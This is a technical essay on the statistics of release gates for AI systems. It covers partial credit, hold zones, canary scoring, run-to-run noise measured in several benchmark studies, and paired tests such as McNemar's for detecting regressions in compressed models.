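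Partial credit makes a difference only when the gate combines several evaluations or when different amounts of credit lead to different actions. Otherwise, it is equivalent to a plain cutoff. Requiring a ramp credit of at least 0.5 is the same as requiring a score of at least 89, and requiring a probability of at least 0.95 is the same as requiring a score of at least 91.6, the strict limit.

In the first case the difference can be large. An assistant whose true score is exactly 90 on all five evaluations, with independent errors, passes 3% of the time if it must reach 90 on every one, since it has a 50% chance on each. If the gate instead requires a mean ramp credit of 0.8, the same assistant passes about 56% of the time. An assistant with a true score of 89 on all five passes the mean-credit gate only about 3% of the time, so most of the extra passes go to systems very close to the threshold.

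### Noise raises the credit

The last two columns of the table show a perverse incentive. When the standard deviation doubles to 2 points, the same score of 89 earns 0.75 on the ramp instead of 0.50, and 0.31 under the probability formula instead of 0.16. As with the no-detected-harm rule, the gate gives more credit because the team knows less about the assistant, even though the assistant has not improved.

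Cutting the test from 400 questions to 100 doubles the noise. A less consistent judge or an assistant that answers more erratically also increases it. A developer can do any of this unintentionally. For example, one who shortens the test to save money will notice that more candidates pass and have no reason to complain.

The probability formula has a partial defence, because more noise lowers the credit for a score above the threshold. A 91, for example, drops from 0.84 to 0.69. The ramp has no defence, because it gives full credit to every score of 90 or above, and more noise can only raise the credit for lower scores. With enough noise, any score below the threshold earns nearly full credit on the ramp, while its credit under the probability formula approaches 0.5.

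One remedy is to fix the standard deviation in advance, using past runs of the incumbent, and to apply the same figure to every candidate. With the ramp fixed at 88 to 90, an assistant with a true score of 89 averages a credit of 0.50 whether its own noise is 1 point or 2, because lucky and unlucky runs cancel. When the ramp widens with the noise, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.67. (A much weaker system still gains from noise under a fixed ramp, as it would under a plain cutoff, because only a lucky run can save it.)

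A gate can also cap the standard deviation it accepts. It uses the measured value up to some maximum, say 1.0, and returns no verdict if the test is noisier, so the developer still has a reason to improve the test.

Accounting for item-sampling error also raises the credit. With σ set to the total error of 1.5 points, a score of 89 earns 0.67 on the ramp and 0.25 under the probability formula. The larger figures are correct for the ramp's stated rule, but it is uncomfortable that admitting more uncertainty makes the gate easier to pass. With a guard band, admitting more uncertainty makes the gate harder to pass.

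### A zero that the average hides

Averaging lets success on one evaluation compensate for failure on another. A gate that requires a mean credit of 0.8 over five evaluations will pass a system with full credit on four and none on the fifth. Credit can't fall below 0, so the system passes whether it scored 88 or 40 on the fifth evaluation.

An assistant with a true score of 92 on four evaluations earns full ramp credit on all four about 91% of the time, which is enough to pass even if it fails the fifth completely. The assistant with exactly 90 on all five passed only 56% of the time. The gate is therefore more likely to pass an assistant that fails one evaluation completely than one that scores 90 on all of them.

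The probability formula always gives less than full credit, so a candidate with four excellent results and one zero averages just under 0.8, and the gate blocks it. This protection depends on a small margin, and if the owner lowers the required average to 0.75, a candidate with four scores of 91.6 and one zero will pass.

Partial credit limits how much a high score can offset a low one. When a gate averages raw scores, a 98 on one evaluation makes up for an 82 on another. Credit stops at 1, so a very high score offsets a failure elsewhere no more than a score that just earns full credit.

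An evaluation shouldn't be included in the average if failing it would be unacceptable regardless of the other results. Pollanen makes this point about gates that require a certain number of passes. Such a gate suits a suite in which every test is a noisy indicator of the same underlying quality, while each mandatory requirement belongs in a separate check that a candidate has to pass. Requiring a minimum credit on each evaluation is a weaker version of the same remedy.

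### Deciding once

Partial credit and hold zones postpone the decision, and each added step can allow for the same noise again. The ramp tolerates misses of up to two standard deviations, the required average of 0.8 adds a little more tolerance, and a reviewer who sees 0.75 may decide that it is close enough.

Retesting can do the most damage. With run noise only, an assistant with a true score of 89 passes a plain 90% threshold 16% of the time. If the team reruns the test after each failure and accepts any single pass, the assistant passes within three runs 40% of the time. If the team instead averages the same three runs and decides once, it passes 4% of the time.

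A hold zone works well when it leads to new evidence and then to one final yes or no. Suppose, still with run noise only, that the gate accepts a first run of 91.6 or more and rejects one below 88.4. Otherwise, it triggers three more runs and passes the assistant if the average of all four is at least 90. An assistant with a true score of 89 then passes less than 3% of the time, and one with a true score of 91 fails less than 3% of the time. With a single run, each error rate would be 16%. The gate triggers extra runs for about 72% of assistants at 89 or 91 but fewer than 1% at 94, so the extra runs go mainly to assistants near the threshold.

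### A hold zone that nobody entered

Maiorano's case study, *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, reports on a gate with an intermediate verdict in regular use. The system was an assistant for marketing analysis, built from eight cooperating agents and still in internal testing. Every code change merged into the main branch triggered a run through a bank of test conversations, which grew from 59 to 133 over four weeks. The gate then checked five measures:

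| Measure | Promote if every measure is | Roll back if any is |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a problem | at least 80% | below 56% |
| Context kept across a conversation | at least 90% | below 63% |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | below 66.5% |
| Answers citing evidence where needed | at least 80% | below 56% |
| Response time (95th percentile) | under 15 seconds | not clearly defined |

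A score between the lower line and the threshold means hold. Setting every lower line at 70% of its threshold makes the hold zone for safety very wide, so a build that fails a third of its safety tests goes to an engineer instead of being rejected automatically. The 70% rule also makes no sense for response time, where lower is better. The published pseudocode compares all measures the same way, so as written it would roll back a build for answering too quickly.

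Of 38 runs, 36 ended in promotion, 2 in rollback and none in a hold. Both rollbacks came at the start, when only 50% of the answers that needed evidence cited any. Afterwards the builds stayed clear of most thresholds. The task measure never fell below 91.5%, partly because Maiorano had set its threshold 12 to 15 points below the usual level. Response time came closest to its threshold, at 14.6 seconds. Because no builds were borderline, the study doesn't test how well a hold zone handles them.

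Maiorano's results also give little reason to trust the gate's other verdicts near the threshold. To check its judgment of individual conversations, Maiorano showed two people 60 of them, including 20 that the gate had failed. They agreed with the gate 67% and 63% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.17 for one and zero for the other. Some of the disagreement doesn't count against the gate, since 16 of the 20 failures were for slow replies, which a transcript doesn't show. But a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also rejected 9 of the 40 conversations that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features and answers that broke off.

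### Fixed limits and an "inconclusive" verdict

NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates*, the manual for its evaluation software, describes a gate that compares a candidate with a baseline on several benchmarks. A typical candidate is a compressed copy of a model, which costs less to run but may have lost some accuracy. The gate's owner sorts the benchmarks into tiers. In the manual's example, a drop of more than 1.0 point on a critical benchmark or more than 1.5 points on a supporting one blocks the release. Advisory benchmarks appear in the report but never block a release.

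The tiers don't give partial credit. A critical or supporting benchmark either passes or breaches its limit, and one breach produces a "no-go" however well the candidate did elsewhere. A required benchmark that nobody ran also produces a "no-go".

NVIDIA's limits are tolerances that the owner picks, with no link to past variation. The gate pairs the two versions' answers by question and computes a 95% confidence interval for the difference, but pass or breach depends only on the measured difference, as in the point-estimate rule from the comparison of release rules above. A third verdict, "inconclusive", is for insufficient evidence. The manual lists two grounds for it, missing per-question results and fewer than 10 paired questions, so noise would never make an evaluation of 400 questions inconclusive.

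On a test like the one in the running example, with each version run once on the same questions, the difference in scores has a standard error of 1.6 points. A candidate exactly as good as the baseline would breach a 1.0-point limit 27% of the time, and one that is truly 2 points worse would pass equally often. With two critical and two supporting benchmarks of this size and independent errors, an equally good candidate would get a "no-go" about 63% of the time. The sample policy also sets a 1.0-point limit on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 questions, where a net loss of one question on a single run is a drop of 3.3 points.

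The example policy usefully adds a second limit for benchmarks with a baseline score under 20%, where it also blocks any relative drop of more than 2%. The reason is that a one-point drop is a relative loss of about 1% from a baseline of 80%, but 10% from a baseline of 10%. The second limit is a reasonable statement of what the owner will accept, but from a 10% baseline it amounts to 0.2 points, and detecting a change that small would take a very large number of questions.

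### Canary scores and the marginal zone

Software companies have used graded verdicts on live services for years. Engineers send a small share of the traffic, perhaps 1%, to a new version, called the canary, and monitor it. Kaul and Phillips, in *Introducing Kayenta*, announced an open-source tool from Google and Netflix that compares the canary with a freshly started copy of the old version. It compares measures such as error rates and response times and produces a score from 0 to 100. A high score promotes the canary, a low one triggers a rollback, and a "marginal" score can send the decision to a person.

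Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* sets out the calculation used by Kayenta, which plugs into the Spinnaker deployment system. For each metric, Kayenta applies the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of readings by rank and so doesn't require normally distributed data. The test yields an estimate of the shift between the versions and a 98% confidence interval around it. Kayenta flags the metric only if the whole interval lies outside a tolerance band, which extends a quarter of the estimated shift either side of zero. If the estimated rise in response time is 20 milliseconds, for instance, Kayenta flags it only if the whole interval lies above 5 milliseconds.

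Because the band is a fraction of the estimate, it behaves differently from a tolerance that an owner has chosen. Suppose the interval extends 2.33 standard errors either side of an estimated increase d, as it would for a normal distribution. The metric is flagged if

d − 2.33 × standard error > 0.25 × d,

which simplifies to d being more than 3.1 standard errors. So the band amounts to a demand for stronger evidence. If the readings become twice as noisy, an increase has to be twice as large before the tool will flag it.

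This happens in one of the guide's own examples, where the owner limits any increase in response time to 20%. The canary's times rise by 23%, but it passes because the readings vary so much that the interval reaches into the tolerance band. Kayenta checks the owner's limit only after finding a statistically significant difference, so it applies the no-detected-harm rule with a second condition. Missing readings can also help a canary pass. By default, a metric without data is left out of the calculation, and a group of metrics with no data scores 100, although the canary fails if half or more of its metrics have no data.

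Each group's score is the percentage of its metrics that pass, and the total is a weighted average of the group scores. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and a marginal mark of 75. With 20 metrics in a single group, a canary that fails one still scores 95 and passes. The guide warns about this and suggests either marking a metric as critical, so that a serious failure sets the whole score to 0, or putting it in a group by itself. With four equally weighted groups, the total is 75 if one group scores 0 and the others pass fully.

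Kayenta sensibly limits the effect of a marginal score. Its suggested analysis consists of three one-hour runs. A run below 75 ends the analysis immediately and a marginal run lets it continue, but the last run must reach 95 or the canary fails. A marginal score therefore isn't enough for a release unless the owner has added a human approval step. One weakness is that the final verdict depends only on the last run, when it could use all three.

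Owners can also adjust the zone as they learn. OpsMx, which sells deployment software, gives the example of a canary that scores 51 when the fail mark is 40 and the pass mark is 70. If someone investigates and finds that the canary was bad, the owner can raise the fail mark to somewhere between 40 and 51, so the tool decides more cases on its own. But one bad canary at 51 is weak grounds for rejecting every later one that scores 50, because a rerun could have given either of them a different score.

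*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes an internal Google system that judges hundreds of thousands of changes a day and returns only pass or fail, or "none" when it can't reach a verdict because the infrastructure is down. One failed check fails the whole change. The designers deliberately left out a confidence score because every rollout tool would have needed its own logic for acting on it. They also worried about producing "artificial confidence scores from a meaningless heuristic".

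The service still uses past variation, but earlier in the process. It learns how each program usually behaves during a change and ignores check failures that are typical for that program. But if engineers keep retrying a harmful change, the service gradually learns to treat the harm as normal and stops flagging it. Any band that updates itself from recent scores can fail this way unless someone keeps bad candidates out of the record.

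### A benchmark that removes lucky gains

MLPerf Training, a contest among computer makers, offers a useful contrast in how it treats luck, although its results don't determine whether anything is released or blocked. Entrants train a standard model until it reaches a set quality, and the shortest time wins. Training involves chance, so some runs reach the target after unusually few epochs, or passes through the training data. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the organisers rescale a result that converged in fewer epochs than the reference version to the expected number. If the reference needs 40 epochs and an entrant finishes in 36 epochs and 90 minutes, scaling in proportion would give 100 minutes.

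The correction goes only one way and gives slow runs no allowance. The organisers also have each entrant repeat the training, discard the fastest and slowest times and average the rest. Even so, results for image tasks remain uncertain by very roughly 2.5% either way, and most others by 5%. MLCommons nevertheless says, in describing version 5.1, that submissions must match the reference's convergence behaviour.

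Partial credit compensates for a score that may have been unlucky, whereas MLPerf's rule removes a gain that may have been lucky. MLPerf's approach makes sense in a contest where every entrant wants a fast run and can choose settings that make one more likely. A release gate has the same problem when a developer submits the best of several attempts, but few credit schemes address it.

### Counting passes

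There is very little direct evidence on whether partial credit works better than a plain cutoff. A fair comparison would apply both rules to the same candidates, whose real quality is known from another source, and count the false releases and false blocks. The self-testing study can't provide this comparison because no build landed in its hold zone, and the NVIDIA and Spinnaker guides explain how to configure a gate without reporting how often it is wrong. There is, however, a mathematical analysis of one simple kind of credit.

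A gate that asks a candidate to pass r of k tests gives each test a credit of 0 or 1 and requires a total. Pass-all is the case where r equals k. In the model described earlier, where each test passes a flawed candidate 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time, Pollanen asks which r a team should choose. If there are Ω flawed candidates for every good one, and the gate passes a fraction F of the flawed and G of the good, then the share of released candidates that are good is

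1 / (1 + Ω × F/G).

Raising r lowers both F and G. Pollanen proves that, in this model, it always lowers F by the larger factor, so a stricter gate always releases a purer set. A team that cares only about purity will therefore always choose pass-all, however many good candidates it rejects. Pollanen recommends setting a purity target and then choosing the most lenient gate that meets it.

With 20 independent tests, 100 flawed candidates for every good one and a purity target of 99%, that gate requires passing 15 of the 20 tests. It passes about 4 flawed candidates in 100,000 and nearly every good one, so the formula gives a purity of 99.6%. Requiring 14 would give 97.5%, which misses the target. Requiring all 20 would bring the purity closer to 100% but keep only 36% of the good candidates. If the tests really are independent, allowing a few failures therefore lowers the purity very little.

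Tests usually aren't independent. A flaw that one test misses will often slip past similar tests, and evaluations marked by the same biased judge will share its errors. Pollanen represents this by giving each candidate a hidden score on every test,

hidden score = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × ε,

where θ and ε are standard normal variables. The team can't see θ, which is drawn once per candidate and affects all its tests, while ε is drawn afresh for each test. The candidate passes a test when its hidden score exceeds a cutoff, chosen so that the 30% and 5% error rates still hold. For a flawed candidate, a high θ means that its flaw is well hidden from the whole suite. The correlation ρ applies to hidden scores within the good group or within the flawed group. A team can't read it off a leaderboard, where scores also move together simply because some models are better than others.

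At a correlation of 0.3, the advantage of forgiveness disappears. A gate that requires 15 of 20 now releases a set in which only 18% are good, and even pass-all reaches just 86%. The team can meet the target only by adding tests, and the number it needs under pass-all rises very steeply:

| Correlation between hidden scores | Tests needed for 99% | Good candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
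| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

These results are calculated from the model, and nobody has observed them in a real test suite. Real tests also differ in their error rates and share several kinds of weakness, whereas the model has one error rate and one kind of shared weakness. Still, the calculations show that a gate's reliability depends heavily on the correlation between tests, which few teams measure. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team has 500 saved versions of a model, of which 10 are good, and requires each to pass all 12 tests. If the correlation is 0.2, as the team assumes, 94% of the versions it releases should be good, with 0.4 false releases expected. If the correlation is really 0.4, 62% should be good, with 4.3 false releases expected. Relaxing the gate to 11 of 12 tests at the assumed correlation would have lowered the share of good releases less, to 79%.

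A team could avoid the model by running its gate on candidates already known to be good or flawed. Pollanen calculates how many it would need to certify the 99% target with 95% confidence, when choosing among 20 possible gates and facing 100 flawed candidates for every good one. Even if the chosen gate keeps at least 30% of the good candidates and lets no flawed ones through, the team needs about 221,000 flawed candidates. Supplying that many would take 450 batches like the one above, and versions saved from the same training run don't count as independent.

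## Measured variation between repeated runs

The running example assumes a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.0 point. Several research groups have measured this standard deviation for real systems by testing each system repeatedly without changing it.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, a coding agent has to fix a reported problem, and automated tests check whether the fix works. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs through which a model reads files and runs commands. They ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

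Each configuration was run ten times, and its best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation. Three of the six standard deviations at that setting were above 1.5, and none was lower than at the model's usual temperature. On one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens and then phrased the next step slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

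The range between the best and worst results is a poor basis for a band because it grows with the number of runs. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, and five span about 2.3. The standard deviation doesn't grow this way, and the normal formulas seem adequate for a test of this size. A standard normality check found no significant departure in 11 of the 12 configurations, although ten runs would reveal only a large one.

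Ten runs are also too few to say which configurations are noisier. If all twelve had the same true standard deviation, the largest estimate would typically be about twice the smallest, and here it was 2.6 times the smallest.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a team runs the old and new versions n times each on the same questions. If each version has a run-to-run standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A conventional two-sided 5% test will detect a real difference Δ in 80% of cases if Δ is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80%. Solving for n gives

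runs of each version ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)².

With the median standard deviation of 1.5, the team needs about 9 runs of each version to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs of each version would take 36,000 attempts, more than half as many as in the whole study. In the running example, the team needs 16 runs of each version to detect a 1-point difference and 64 to detect a half-point difference. Even with these numbers of runs, it will miss one real difference in five. Comparing one version with a fixed threshold takes half as many runs, since only one of the two numbers is noisy.

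Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs than the average score on a benchmark of hundreds of tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late and asked them to improve it. They scored each finished program on a million flights that the agents never saw. The score is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The starting program scored 0.7148.

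The researchers combined three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst pairings' averages. A team that ran two agents three times each on the same model and kept the one with the higher average would have chosen the weaker agent in 28% to 44% of cases. By the formula, a team would need 39 runs of each agent to distinguish the two most different agents on one model, and 113 on the other. These counts are probably too low, because the researchers picked the widest gaps after seeing the results. They recommend planning for the smallest difference that would change the decision, as Jarmak does.

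### Real regressions inside the band

The flight study included a planned change of model. The three agents averaged 0.7471 with the larger model, GLM-5.3, and 0.7380 with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, where the typical standard deviation was 0.0104. If a team uses the larger model and assumes that its runs vary by the same amount, its 95% noise band is about 0.727 to 0.767. The smaller model's average falls inside that band, so even a well-measured band can miss a change of model.

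If the team switches to the smaller model to save money, it loses more than a quarter of the improvement over the starting program. The measured difference is seven times its standard error, so the loss is real. Yet a single run of the smaller model would fall below the band only about 14% of the time. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared one run of each model, the smaller one did better 28% of the time.

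A composite score can hide larger changes. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that a software company runs every night to catch regressions in its coding assistant. It has 32 test points, made up of 16 scenarios that each run with a neutral and a rude simulated user. A quality index from 0 to 100 averages the pass rate on mechanical checks, such as whether the project's own tests succeed, with five scores from a judge model for qualities such as instruction following and tool use.

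Five runs of the assistant with the model GLM-5.1 had a mean index of 67.3 and a standard deviation of 0.94. The prediction interval for five runs extends about three standard deviations either way, so the team's band would be 64.4 to 70.1. The same assistant running on DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 64.8, which is inside the band. But its score fell from 73 to 62 for tool use and from 57 to 50 for following instructions. A rise from 72.5% to 87.5% on the mechanical checks offset much of the loss.

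Averaging six scores makes the index steadier, but it also divides any change in one of them by six. A 12-point fall in the pass rate on the mechanical checks would lower the index by only 2 points, well within the band. A team that cares about one component therefore needs a separate band for it.

### Why the noise gathers in borderline tasks

The mechanical checks make up one sixth of the index but produced 60.5% of its variance. Of the 32 test points, 15 passed these checks in all five runs, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Podivilov and colleagues call these 16 points a small set, although they are half of the benchmark.

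If a system solves a task with probability p, that task adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number solved. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. It is zero for a task that the system always or never solves. In the running example, all the run noise comes from the 64 questions that the assistant answers correctly half the time.

The number of borderline tasks varies greatly between systems. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer, and the score changed between runs on only two of them. The table compares this result with those of three other systems. The figures for the first two are averages over every possible choice of five runs from ten.

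| System and test | Average pass rate | Tasks with mixed results in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 34% | 37% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 64% | 27% |
| GLM-5.1, AgentLens mechanical checks | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, desktop tasks | 87% | 4% |

The average score sets an upper limit on the noise. If the questions vary independently, the run-to-run standard deviation can't exceed the total standard error, which for N questions and an average score of m is

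√(m(1 − m)/N).

For a given average score, the standard deviation between runs is largest when every question has the same chance of success. With 400 questions, this maximum is 2.5 points at an average of 50%, 1.5 points at 90%, and 0.5 points at 99%. Scores near 0% or 100% cannot vary much because most questions must be almost certain failures or successes.

A band measured at one score level can be badly wrong at another. Suppose a team sets a band of 2 points either side while its assistant averages 90%, and the assistant later improves to 99%. If a new version then scores 97.5%, its error rate has more than doubled and the drop is at least three standard deviations of the current noise, but the score is still within 2 points and would be dismissed as ordinary fluctuation. On a harder test where the assistant averages 60%, the standard deviation could be as high as 2.4 points, and at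 that level the same band would cause frequent false alarms.

Two versions with the same average can also have different amounts of noise. An assistant that always answers the same 360 of 400 questions correctly scores 90% every time, while the one in the running example varies by a point. A standard deviation set in advance from the incumbent's runs may therefore be wrong for a candidate with more or fewer borderline questions.

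### Using the results on each question

Five total scores give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs, as the small desktop test shows. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.6% in four runs and 87.6% in the fifth, a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Each task was worth 2 points, and both unstable tasks happened to fail in the same run. If they had failed in different runs, the average would have been the same but the standard deviation would have been 1.1 points.

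A five-run prediction interval around the average of 90.8% extends down to 85.4%. A new version could therefore permanently lose three tasks that the agent had solved in every run, score 85.6%, and stay inside the band. The task-by-task results would show the loss immediately. A single new failure could still be chance, since some of the 42 tasks the agent had solved in all five runs may be slightly unreliable. The team can check by rerunning just the tasks that failed.

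The same records give a much better estimate of the noise. The team calculates the sample variance of each question's results over the five runs, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and then adds up these variances. If the questions vary independently, the sum estimates the variance of the total number correct. In the running example, the estimated standard deviation would usually be within about 4% of the true value, whereas the five totals leave it anywhere between 0.6 and 2.9 points. The estimate is better because it uses information from 64 uncertain questions instead of five totals.

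Applying this method to the AgentLens counts gives a standard deviation of about 6 points for the pass rate on the mechanical checks. A gate that used only that score from a single run would need a tolerance band of roughly ±12 points.

The method misses any disturbance that affects many questions in the same run, such as an overloaded server. The total scores include such disturbances, so a team should also calculate the standard deviation from the totals. If that figure is clearly larger than the method's over many runs, the questions probably share a source of noise.

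### Separating the judge's noise from the system's

When a model judges the answers, scores vary between runs because of noise in both the judge and the system being tested. If the two sources of noise are independent, their variances add. The team can measure the judge's part by saving one set of transcripts and having the judge score it several times.

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores vary between full reruns and how much they vary from marking alone, on a benchmark of 258 tasks in which an assistant has to act on images that a simulated user sends. They ran two models through the whole benchmark three times, and separately had the judge mark a fixed set of each model's transcripts three times. For GPT-5.4, the standard deviation was 1.21 points for full reruns and 0.95 for marking alone. Subtracting the marking variance from the rerun variance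 leaves 0.56, so the agent and the simulated user together contribute a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. By this estimate, the judge accounts for more than 60% of the variance.

The results for the other model, Kimi K2.6, show how rough that estimate is. Its standard deviation was 0.70 for full reruns and 0.79 for marking alone, so subtracting the marking variance from the total gives a negative variance, which is impossible. With three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Ma and colleagues' data support their conclusion that both kinds of noise are small compared with the gaps between strong and weak models, but a release gate usually has to separate versions that are much closer together.

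The source of the variation is clearer in the flight study because it had no judge. Rerunning a finished program from scratch changed its score by about 0.0002, and the choice of test flights added an error of about 0.0005. Both are much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.0107, so nearly all the variation came from the agents producing different programs.

Whether to repeat the runs or the marking depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose the 1.0 point in the running example consists of 0.8 from the assistant and 0.6 from the judge, whose squares add up to 1. Marking each answer four times reduces the total to √(0.64 + 0.36/4), or 0.85 points, and further marking cannot reduce it below 0.8. Running the assistant four times and marking each run once reduces it to 0.5. Extra marking may still be worthwhile when an agent takes hours to finish a task, since the judge only has to read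 the transcript.

### A band inferred from different questions

Teams that can't repeat their runs sometimes estimate the noise from results they already have. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly edits an AI agent to improve its answers to questions about long chat histories. The program keeps an edit only if the agent's accuracy on 100 held-out questions doesn't fall. Nakajima estimates the noise at roughly 2 to 4 points either way, based on how much the unedited agent's score differed between runs of the program.

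Those runs used different questions. Five starting scores, each on its own set of 100 from the same pool of 500, were 71%, 74%, 77%, 78% and 78%, a standard deviation of 3.1 points. If the agent had no run noise and always answered the same 75.6% of the pool correctly, random sets of 100 would still give scores with a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. Nakajima's sets were stratified to balance the mix of questions, which would lower this figure somewhat. The differences in questions could therefore explain the entire spread, and the run noise could be almost anything from zero upwards.

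The band is also a poor fit for this gate, which tests the agent with and without each edit on the same 100 questions, because what matters there is how many answers change. In one of the five runs, the program accepted six edits, and the final agent corrected seven answers and broke six, finishing only one point above where it started. If 13 answers change at random, the difference has a standard deviation of √13, or 3.6 points, and a useless edit will gain at least 2 points 29% of the time. Nakajima suggests raising the required gain from zero to about 2 points, but many useless edits would still pass. A further proposal addresses the problem more directly by stopping when new edits no longer correct clearly more answers than they break.

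### What stays the same in every rerun

Reruns don't measure item-sampling error, which can be larger than the run-to-run noise. One Devstral-2 configuration averaged 63.5% on the 500 SWE-bench tasks, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.1 points. The formula from the running example gives it an item-sampling error of about 1.9 points. New data also had a large effect in the flight study, where the finished programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting program when tested on flights from the following year.

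Repeated marking by one judge doesn't reveal that judge's bias. On 100 transcripts, the judge that Ma and colleagues used passed 34%, while a majority vote of three human experts passed 44%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 48.8% on the benchmark with that judge and 58.5% with another, a gap about ten times the standard deviation across repeated markings.

Scores can also depend on how a provider serves the model. The five AgentLens repeats all ran GLM-5.1 on the company's own machines. The same model scored 60.6 when the company reached it through an outside service, about seven standard deviations lower.

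Reruns made close together also provide little evidence of how results will change later. In the flight study, the first and second halves of the GLM-5.3 runs had almost identical averages, but those runs took only two days.

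## Tests of gates on changes known to be good or bad

One way to test a release gate is to give it a system that someone has deliberately made worse. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) did this with a gate for prompts that sort customer support tickets. One altered prompt left out key safety rules, and another skewed the sorting. Maiorano ran each prompt on two sets of 60 tickets, and the gate blocked both prompts on both sets.

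This was mostly an easy test. Without the safety rules, no answer passed the policy check, so almost any threshold would have caught the problem. The skewed prompt was harder to catch on one of the two sets, where it scored within two tickets of the original on every quality measure. A rerun of the original prompt might have differed by as much, and Maiorano doesn't report whether the gate would have blocked such a rerun. The test also needed to include harmless changes, because a gate that blocks everything would have got all four results right.

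### Counting lost and gained answers

Companies that run language models try to cut costs, for instance by storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. The compressed model may be slightly worse or just as good. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's test, published in 1947, to tell the two cases apart.

One comparison was between the original Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and a version with its weights stored in 8 bits. Both answered 1,192 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark.

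| | Compressed version right | Compressed version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 324 | 17 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 847 |

The original got 341 questions right and the compressed version 328, a drop of 1.1 points. The 1,171 questions with matching results don't help to decide which version is better. On the other 21, the compressed version lost 17 correct answers and gained 4. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 21 would be like a coin flip, and the chance of 17 or more losses would be

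(5,985 + 1,330 + 210 + 21 + 1) / 2²¹ = 7,547 / 2,097,152 = 0.36%.

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 17, 18, 19, 20 and 21 losses. The result is the p-value, the probability of at least 17 losses if the versions are equally good. Kübler and colleagues call this test the exact one-sided McNemar test. It is exact because it counts the possibilities instead of using a normal approximation, and one-sided because it tests only for losses.

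Comparing the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would have missed this 1.1-point drop. Each score has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the difference between them would have a standard error of 1.9 points, and the drop would look like noise.

However, GPQA was the benchmark on which this version did worst out of six, and the worst of six results will often look bad by chance. To allow for that, Kübler and colleagues simulate the coin flips for all six benchmarks many times and record the worst result each time, which gives a p-value of 1.4%. They also pool the questions from all six benchmarks. There the compressed version lost 577 answers and gained 549, for a p-value of 21%. Pooling is better than the worst-benchmark test at finding a small loss that affects every benchmark, but worse at finding a loss in just one. A third test combines the six separate p-values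 as a compromise. The researchers flag a version if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%, so a version as good as the original could have up to a 15% chance of being flagged.

### Harmless changes and small losses

Nobody knows in advance whether a compressed version is worse, so Kübler and colleagues also made four changes that should not affect the model's answers. They ran the same model again, switched to different serving software, used one processor instead of eight, and moved to an older type of processor. Rounding differences changed the marks on 1.3% to 2.8% of the 25,282 questions, even at temperature 0. In the plain rerun, 328 of the 331 changed marks were on competition mathematics, probably because a long solution gives a tiny rounding difference more chances to change the answer.

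The table compares three of these harmless changes with three kinds of compression. The p-values come from the pooled test.

| Change | Answers lost | Answers gained | Drop in score | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same setup, run again | 163 | 168 | none | 63% |
| One processor instead of eight | 302 | 305 | none | 56% |
| Older processors | 327 | 363 | none | 92% |
| 8-bit weights and calculations | 1,095 | 1,106 | none | 60% |
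| 8-bit cache, small model | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 points | 0.002% |
| 8-bit cache, large model | 453 | 395 | 0.29 points | 2.5% |

The cache holds intermediate results for the text a model has already processed. The large model is Llama-3.3 70B, which answered 20,282 questions.

The tests flagged none of the four harmless changes. A tight limit on each benchmark's score would have been less reliable. For example, changing the serving software lowered the score on a 541-question instruction-following benchmark by 0.9 points, or five questions.

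Kübler and colleagues compared their tests with two rules of thumb from earlier research, one of which treats a drop of up to 2 points as negligible. Their method flagged eight of the 13 compressed versions they tried. Only two of those eight had dropped by more than 2 points, one of them by 39 points, apparently because of a bug in the serving software. The 2-point rule missed both losses in the table because neither exceeded 2 points. That is a mistake only if the 2 points were meant as an allowance for noise, since an owner who has decided to accept a 2-point loss should let both versions through.

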